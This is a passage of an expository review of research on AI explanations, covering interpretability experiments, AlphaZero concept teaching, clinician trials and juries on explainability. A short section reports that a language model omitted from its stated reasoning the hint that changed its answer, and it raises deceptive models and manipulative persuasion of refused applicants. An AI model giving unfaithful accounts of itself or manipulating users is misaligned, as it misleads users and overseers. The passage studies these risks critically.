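These participants never saw how their algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of showing people how a model works, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021). In their four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

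The model worked like a scorecard and used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. On ordinary apartments, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

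People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted it best. They had only two numbers to work with, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights, so in this case disclosing more of the model made it harder to predict. Most people can't do eight multiplications and a sum in their heads.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake by the model. The model did not account for whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Everyone who had the model's help overestimated the price, but people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated figure. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels,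 produced the same result.

The effect depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who were then shown the weights corrected the mistake as well as everyone else. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse, but with it they did not differ significantly from the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distract people from a case's odd features. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the warning told people exactly where to look.

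The weights were very useful to the researchers, who saw how strongly bathrooms affected the model's predictions and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. Doctors found the asthma rule in a similar way, by reading a pneumonia model. Visible weights can therefore help someone looking for a model's faults, but they may not help someone who has to judge one case after another, as the participants did and as a clerk working through loan files does.

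A small pilot study also found that people had started to learn from the model. Those who saw the two weights gave estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's, even before they saw its predictions. They had probably learned what a bathroom and a square foot were worth. The model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments, so learning from it would usually help them, but they could also learn to overvalue bathrooms.

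### Finding something in AlphaZero to teach

The best chess programs have been stronger than any person for decades, so people have a lot to learn from them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

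To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers compared the network's activations along a preferred continuation with those along an inferior one. They treated a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that separates the two, and searched for

the *v* with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step *t*

zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the lists of activations at step *t* of the preferred and inferior continuations. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, as in Steerling's scores. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with activations of (1, 5, 2) on the preferred continuation and (1, 2, 4) on the inferior one. Setting *v* to (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the preferred continuation and 2 for the inferior one, so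 it meets the condition. A list of zeros would meet it too, so a working search also has to require some minimum difference. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produces a great many candidates, and most are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve its play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
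- **Novelty:** They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's activations, using positions from AlphaZero's games and then positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both filters. The novelty filter measures what appears in human games, which can differ from what people know, because a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to play it.

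### Teaching the grandmasters

The researchers had no names for the surviving concepts, so they taught them by example. This avoided the need for new words, which some of the researchers have argued for elsewhere. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations shown. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

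In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king exposed. In one continuation, this made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid because the queen is worth much more. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

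All four grandmasters improved overall:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. Either way, that player solved only one more puzzle than before.

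Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

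There was also no control group. The grandmasters might have improved just because the first round taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced are less easily influenced. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in random positions. They made this comparison only for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions. With only four puzzles per concept before and after, a slightly easier second set could also explain some of the gains.

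The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, so its move is usually a good standard, but a player who found another strong move got no credit. The score therefore measures how well people predict AlphaZero, and it is evidence of better chess only to the extent that AlphaZero is right. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. They may have learned to recognise the idea without trusting it.

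### From grandmasters to everyone else

The study makes it plausible that people can learn at least some concepts that a machine discovered on its own. However, the pupils were all current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues chose players at this level because they expected the new concepts to be just beyond what such players already knew, and they say that other people may need to be taught differently.

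A beginner could memorise the bishop move but would not see why the pawn mattered. Popowski and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which chess experts could reconstruct a board after a brief look because they saw groups of pieces where novices saw single ones. An idea that is compact for a grandmaster may be a long list of unrelated facts for a beginner. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans might learn from a model's examples much as the grandmasters did. Such learning is harder to check in medicine, though, because the right diagnosis is often less certain than the result of a chess game.

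A refused loan applicant has no such background and no practice cases, but she probably doesn't need a new concept. She already knows what a missed payment and a change of bank are, and only has to find out that they counted against her.

She also needs an explanation that she can repeat to somebody else, which the grandmasters didn't need. They could use a concept without being able to define it, and even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. This ability is a real kind of understanding, but a judge couldn't check it against a record or use it to overturn a decision.

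### Models that teach their users

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should explain themselves to people in conversation. In agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and offers explanations that the user hasn't thought to ask for. Over several exchanges, the user builds a better mental model of the system, which they can use to predict what it will do.

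Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term plans, then choose puzzles accordingly. A lender's system could do something similar for a refused applicant. It might prompt her to predict the decision if she had been in her job for a full year and, if she got this wrong, explain how the lender treats short job histories.

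Kim and colleagues suggest how to test the idea but report no experiment. A person could discuss with a model what it considers a good answer, then predict how it will rate answers they haven't seen. If the correct prediction isn't known, researchers could measure success at a task instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. Such tests are hard to repeat because every user has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, but they accept that the real aim is to teach people and that researchers must eventually test this on them.

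They also acknowledge that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, so they recommend inspecting the model's internals directly for high-stakes safety work, especially if the model might be deceptive. For researchers who want to question such a model, they propose changing its internal numbers during the conversation and checking whether its account matches the effects. They compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery.

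Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. In Anthropic's experiments with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out the hint that had changed its answer. A model that teaches a user a false account of itself could leave the user more confident but no better informed. Testing the user on ordinary cases might not reveal the problem, just as people who believed an algorithm counted retweets could predict it perfectly when it actually counted likes. The test would have to include cases in which the model's account and the likely alternatives lead to different predictions.

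A conversation also leaves no fixed explanation that other people can examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end. But two loan applicants would still get different summaries of the same system, each adapted to what that applicant already believed. The proposal also assumes that the model is trying to help the user understand, whereas a lender might instead train its system to persuade applicants to accept a refusal.

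## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions and trust

A clerk who can predict what a lender's model will do may still not know when it is wrong, and so may pass on its mistakes. To test whether explanations help people recognize when a model is wrong, researchers ask them to make a decision with advice from an AI model, and give some groups an explanation of the advice. Many of the trials with professionals are in medicine.

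### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the medical journal *JAMA*. The participants worked in hospitals across 13 American states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. HealthDay (2023) reported that they diagnosed two patients without AI as a baseline and six more with a model's ratings. Along with the ratings, half of the participants got heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that the model used most.

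Some of the ratings came from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives these results:

| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of about 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
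| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas such as bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, but this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. The loss from biased models was also much larger than the gains from unbiased ones. At these rates, a tool without heatmaps would do more harm than good if it was biased for more than one patient in five (2.9 / 14.2 ≈ 20%).

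Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice the colour outside the lungs, take it as a sign that the model wasn't using the lungs, discard the rating and diagnose the patient unaided. Nothing on the image referred to age. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The trial suggests that clinicians can miss even a crude fault in such a review.

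### Accuracy, reliance and trust

An explanation can affect how accurate people's decisions are, how they use the model's advice, and how they feel about the model. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, the extent to which the model changes a person's answer. Reliance is appropriate if the person follows the model when it is better than their own judgement and ignores it when it is worse. Following a worse model is over-reliance, and ignoring a better one is under-reliance.

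Suppose a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia. The model is right about 80 of them, and explanations make the doctor trust it more:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct advice followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 86 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

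Trust rises and the doctor follows the model more often, but four more patients get the wrong diagnosis. A trial that used only the 80 correct pieces of advice would find that explanations raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but tested them only with correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have hurt performance.

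Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

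### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent result concerns explanations in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with images, from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked alone, and the others got help from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

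| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on reliance don't clearly support this. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. These percentages are based on few cases, because GPT-4 got only four or five of the 20 wrong in these formats.

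Some of the benefit probably came from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. The step-by-step group still did best after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

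The ranked lists did worst, although they resemble the way doctors normally work through possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. They apparently treated the list of possibilities as a recommendation.

Other trials give less support for written reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians revised their diagnoses after seeing a language model's answer and again after seeing its chain of thought. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the chain of thought did not reduce this effect.

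Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype network, a model whose estimates are explained by showing similar training images. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with explanations too. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates. It fell to 14.3 days with the explanations, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by always accepting its estimates.

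Explanations made these clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates, but they didn't significantly change trust or appropriate reliance. Individual responses varied widely. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would. The people who did better tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped.

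The same pattern appeared in a trial with 35 neurosurgeons, which the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as low risk of bias. Their accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also had heatmaps, but this further gain was not significant.

Explanations might help patients more than specialists, since patients have more to learn. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople judged radiology reports with a model's help, and explanations were associated with more accurate judgements. But the researchers scored the majority vote of several readers, whereas a patient usually reads a report alone.

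### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Thirteen measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Ten studies measured attitudes such as trust, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three.

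Clinicians should trust advice less when it is wrong, and explanations had that effect in two of the studies. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so it is often impossible to tell why an explanation helped or failed.

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 370 results from 106 experiments on medical and other tasks. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

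(average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second figure would mean a loss of 2.3 points. Explanations from the AI did not significantly change either comparison.

What mattered more was whether people were better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same procedure for different tasks:

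| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The results suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Refused loan applicants and patients usually lack the knowledge to do this, as did the people judging hotel reviews. An explanation would have to supply that knowledge, and on average the explanations in these experiments did not.

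Some explanations could have helped and others done harm without this showing in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the type of AI but had too few experiments to check. They have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and adds them to a running analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reported results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

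This time, AI that explained itself was associated with larger gains over people working alone. Language models can give reasons in words, which may be more useful than a heatmap or a list of weights. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also differ from those without them in other ways, such as the kind of task. The gain is also relative to people without AI, so it doesn't show that explanations help people reject bad advice. The AI agents may have misread some papers too, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

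### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation was easy to check, such as a marked path that people could follow to see whether it reached the exit. Paying people more for correct answers also made them more careful.

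This may be why many medical explanations fail. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but the doctor still has to do almost all the work of diagnosing the patient. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify. By contrast, a clerk who learns that a lender's model counted a missed payment in March can easily check this in the bank's records, though the clerk still can't tell whether the model gave the payment too much weight.

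Similar past cases can also help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which non-experts made predictions from tables of facts or short texts. Only explanations that showed similar examples improved overall performance, while highlighting the important features did not. If a clerk sees that the two most similar past applicants both repaid their loans, the clerk has a reason to doubt a prediction that the current applicant won't. But the examples must have known outcomes, and the clerk has to agree that they are similar in the ways that matter.

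Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

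Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation seemed to protect participants in the apartment-price experiments, but Jackson and colleagues found one clinical study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation first. People who have committed to a wrong answer may stick to it when the model is right, so committing first is most useful when the person's own judgement is fairly good.

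### Explaining an unfavourable court ruling

Trust is another reason to explain a decision, besides accuracy. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study of trust in courts by researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

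On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked and to 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation, so both groups still leaned towards appealing on average.

The researchers attribute 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust to respect, the feeling that the court took people seriously. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show that a court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. If so, the greater acceptance is legitimate. Someone who gets no reasons may appeal just to find out what happened, and an explanation could spare them the cost of a hopeless case.

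The explanations may instead have persuaded people to give up appeals they should have made. An explanation of how the AI works in general does not show litigants whether it made a mistake in their own case. Yet it lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself (0.93 points). People could reasonably take a sound process as some evidence of a sound ruling. But if feeling respected accounts for most of the effect, a polite but false explanation might lower the intention to appeal as much as a true one.

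A lower rate of appeals fits both readings. Suppose a court decides 100 cases and gets 20 wrong, and 60 of the losing parties would appeal without an explanation:

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 60 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 9 of 20 | 36 of 80 | 45 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 18 of 20 | 27 of 80 | 45 |

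The second explanation helps people correct twice as many wrong rulings as the first, but a court that counted only appeals would see no difference between them. To distinguish between the two readings, researchers would have to plant errors in some rulings and see whether the explanations made people more likely to appeal those rulings.

In an online experiment with 929 people, the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer and colleagues varied how transparent an AI system was and whether its decision favoured the participant. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust, acceptance and perceived fairness. High trust in a lender's system may therefore mean only that it approves most applicants.

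### From the laboratory to real decisions

People who imagine losing a court case don't face the consequences and haven't lived through the events in dispute. A real litigant might know that the ruling rests on a false statement and appeal no matter how respectful the explanation is. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) looked for studies of people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system, and found none.

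Medical studies have similar limits. Of the 45 that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys and 17 took place in simulated settings, leaving two in real clinics. Twelve used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Only one followed clinicians' decisions over time, and none examined the effect of giving clinicians feedback on their performance. A radiologist who spent a month using the product from the mammography experiment would probably learn that it was often wrong. But if a product is wrong only once in a thousand scans, radiologists get little practice at catching its errors, and a short trial can hardly measure how well they catch them.

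Many of the experiments outside medicine use crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. In the maze experiments, people were more careful when they earned more for being right, so crowd workers may rely on an AI where a loan officer or judge would check it. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Neither result shows how an applicant would use an explanation when her own loan is at stake.

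In practice, clinicians may also trust AI too little. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital trials in which clinicians rejected the AI's recommendations when these conflicted with their initial judgement, so the AI made no difference to patients' outcomes. An explanation that makes people more sceptical would help the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but it could make these clinicians even less likely to use good advice.

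## Interviews and citizens' juries on what different groups need

In most experiments on explanations, researchers choose the explanation and participants have to use it. Interviews can show which explanations organisations provide, and what people would ask for if they had a choice. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then vote. Neither method tests whether people would understand the explanations they ask for.

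### Who gets explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Engineers were the most common readers of explanations and used them to check models before release. Of the eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers and three served loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. None served the people the decisions affected. One healthcare system produced counterfactual explanations about access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but they went to engineers rather than patients.

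The interviews suggested several reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, so organisations were reluctant to show them to customers. But a refused applicant would badly want to know that the model had relied on such a pattern. Realistic counterfactuals were also hard to compute, and some explanations could reveal private information.

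In March 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute put similar questions to people who build, buy and oversee AI systems. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), senior executives in one discussion thought some organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse and that cost was more likely to be the real obstacle.

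Interviews with people who build news recommendation systems found even less use of these methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the *Los Angeles Times*. None said their organisation used explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one thought engineers there probably used some for debugging. Most debugging was manual. For example, engineers picked a few users and checked whether their recommendations made sense.

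Three organisations had built dashboards that show editors what the recommender is doing. These can be valuable because editors notice things that engineers miss. At one organisation, the software had linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors warned that this might be inappropriate.

Some interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. This is weak evidence, since readers may not know that a recommender chose their articles or whom to ask about it. A bad recommendation also does a reader very little harm, so one can infer little from this about what refused loan applicants want.

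### How training changes the way people read an explanation

Engineers get most of the explanations, but they don't always understand them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about the SHAP software and a package for additive models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Even a model designed to be interpretable can therefore mislead a trained reader. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and laypeople made similar mistakes.

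*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots took the same steps but explained them differently, so any difference in their ratings came from the explanations. One robot gave reasons for its actions in words, another only described its actions, and the third displayed the numbers that determined its choices, which were estimates of how good each action would be. If the third robot showed 0.7 for left and 0.4 for right, for example, viewers could tell that it would go left but not why.

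People with and without AI training both trusted the numbers more than they should have. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), people without training took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, even when they couldn't understand them. People with training thought they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when the meaning was unclear, and were more prone to trust them too much. A refusal letter that gives a risk score of 0.62 could therefore impress both the applicant and a data scientist who reads it for her, without explaining the refusal to either. But Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, such as how intelligent each robot seemed, and not whether people could predict what the robots would do.

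Knowledge of the subject also matters. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and criticised the model when the two didn't match. Non-specialists could learn about the model only from the explanation, which was mostly not enough.

Different groups need different explanations, but people within a group may not need personal ones. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested whether gender, age, experience and personality affected how people used and understood explanations from a model that detects toxic comments. It concluded that laypeople may be more alike than different, and that designers should perhaps concentrate on larger differences between groups. A lender might then need only one letter for all applicants and a separate document for its auditors.

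### What doctors and teachers would do with the information

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with an explanation. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that assigns students to courses. Each talked through their decisions while looking at a mock-up of the system's screen.

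The researchers sorted the answers into 12 categories of information and 60 actions. The categories include the facts about the person that affected the output, what other inputs would have produced, where the data came from, and how to get help. Participants most often mentioned outside sources against which they could check the system. Mansi and colleagues emphasise what the two professions have in common, but the interviews also contain clear differences:

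| Information wanted | Doctors | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sources | Medical research and practice guidelines | State teaching standards and average scores |
| Colleagues' experience | Obstacles to treatment that other doctors had met | Differences between students who look the same on paper |
| Other people involved | Doctors whose treatments might conflict with theirs | Counsellors, who should consult teachers before placing a student |
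| Speed of help with a problem | About 20 minutes for a medical question | Much less than a semester |

The headings are the same for both groups, but almost everything under them differs. A designer could reuse the list as questions to ask people in a new profession, but not as a finished explanation.

Much of the information the doctors and teachers wanted was about things other than the model's computation. A doctor with even a perfectly faithful account of how the system chose a dose still wouldn't know whether the patient could afford the drug, or whom to call if the dose looked wrong.

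Half of the 60 actions are purely mental, such as comparing options or deciding how far to trust the system. The researchers counted 2,190 instances of these, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 direct interactions with the system. These totals depend heavily on what counts as an action. One doctor said that information about the model would make them trust it more, and admitted that this was "not an active verb". If increased trust counts as an action, an explanation that only makes doctors more trusting is actionable, although in experiments greater trust has sometimes led people to accept more wrong advice.

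The study also can't show whether people would use the information they asked for. The mock-up already contained features such as a search bar, which may have suggested some of the requests, and none of its buttons worked. Mansi and colleagues interviewed no patients or students, who might have wanted other things. But one teacher, told that a system was 95% accurate, asked on students' behalf what happens to the other 5%, and whether they would know how to correct the mistake.

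### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

The ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, and lasted five days. After hearing from experts, the jurors chose between three imaginary systems:

- **System A** was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, so that people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
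- **System B** was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, which showed which factors mattered but not how.
- **System C** was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

They voted separately on four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes of all 36 jurors:

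| Preferred system | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75%, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: 85%, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: 95%, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For medical decisions, most jurors wanted the right answer quickly and thought an explanation could come later or wouldn't change anything. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, they wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias. The juries didn't discuss loans, but the same reasons would apply to an applicant who was refused one.

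The votes don't show everything jurors wanted. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for a patient to get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one, which would also have meant more failed transplants. Professionals' stated preferences may be just as sensitive to a loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians didn't have to give up any accuracy for it.

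The choice offered to the jurors was also artificial. Readable models for tables of data often come within a percentage point of the accuracy of the best black boxes, so a recruiter or lender might not have to give up 10 or 20 points for an explanation. The ICO acknowledges this criticism and says it simplified the choice to find out how much jurors valued explanations.

The accuracy figures also leave out any mistakes that people might catch and correct. Out of 100 patients, System A would get 25 wrong and System C would get 5 wrong. If doctors could use System A's explanations to correct 20 of its 25 mistakes without overruling any correct answers, they would match System C's accuracy. Trials with clinicians suggest that this is very optimistic for medicine. It may be more realistic in recruitment, where an applicant can immediately see that the system has overlooked her degree.

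Some industry participants asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed themselves. The witnesses may also have influenced the jurors. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, but in the other two cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from rejected applicants or offenders.

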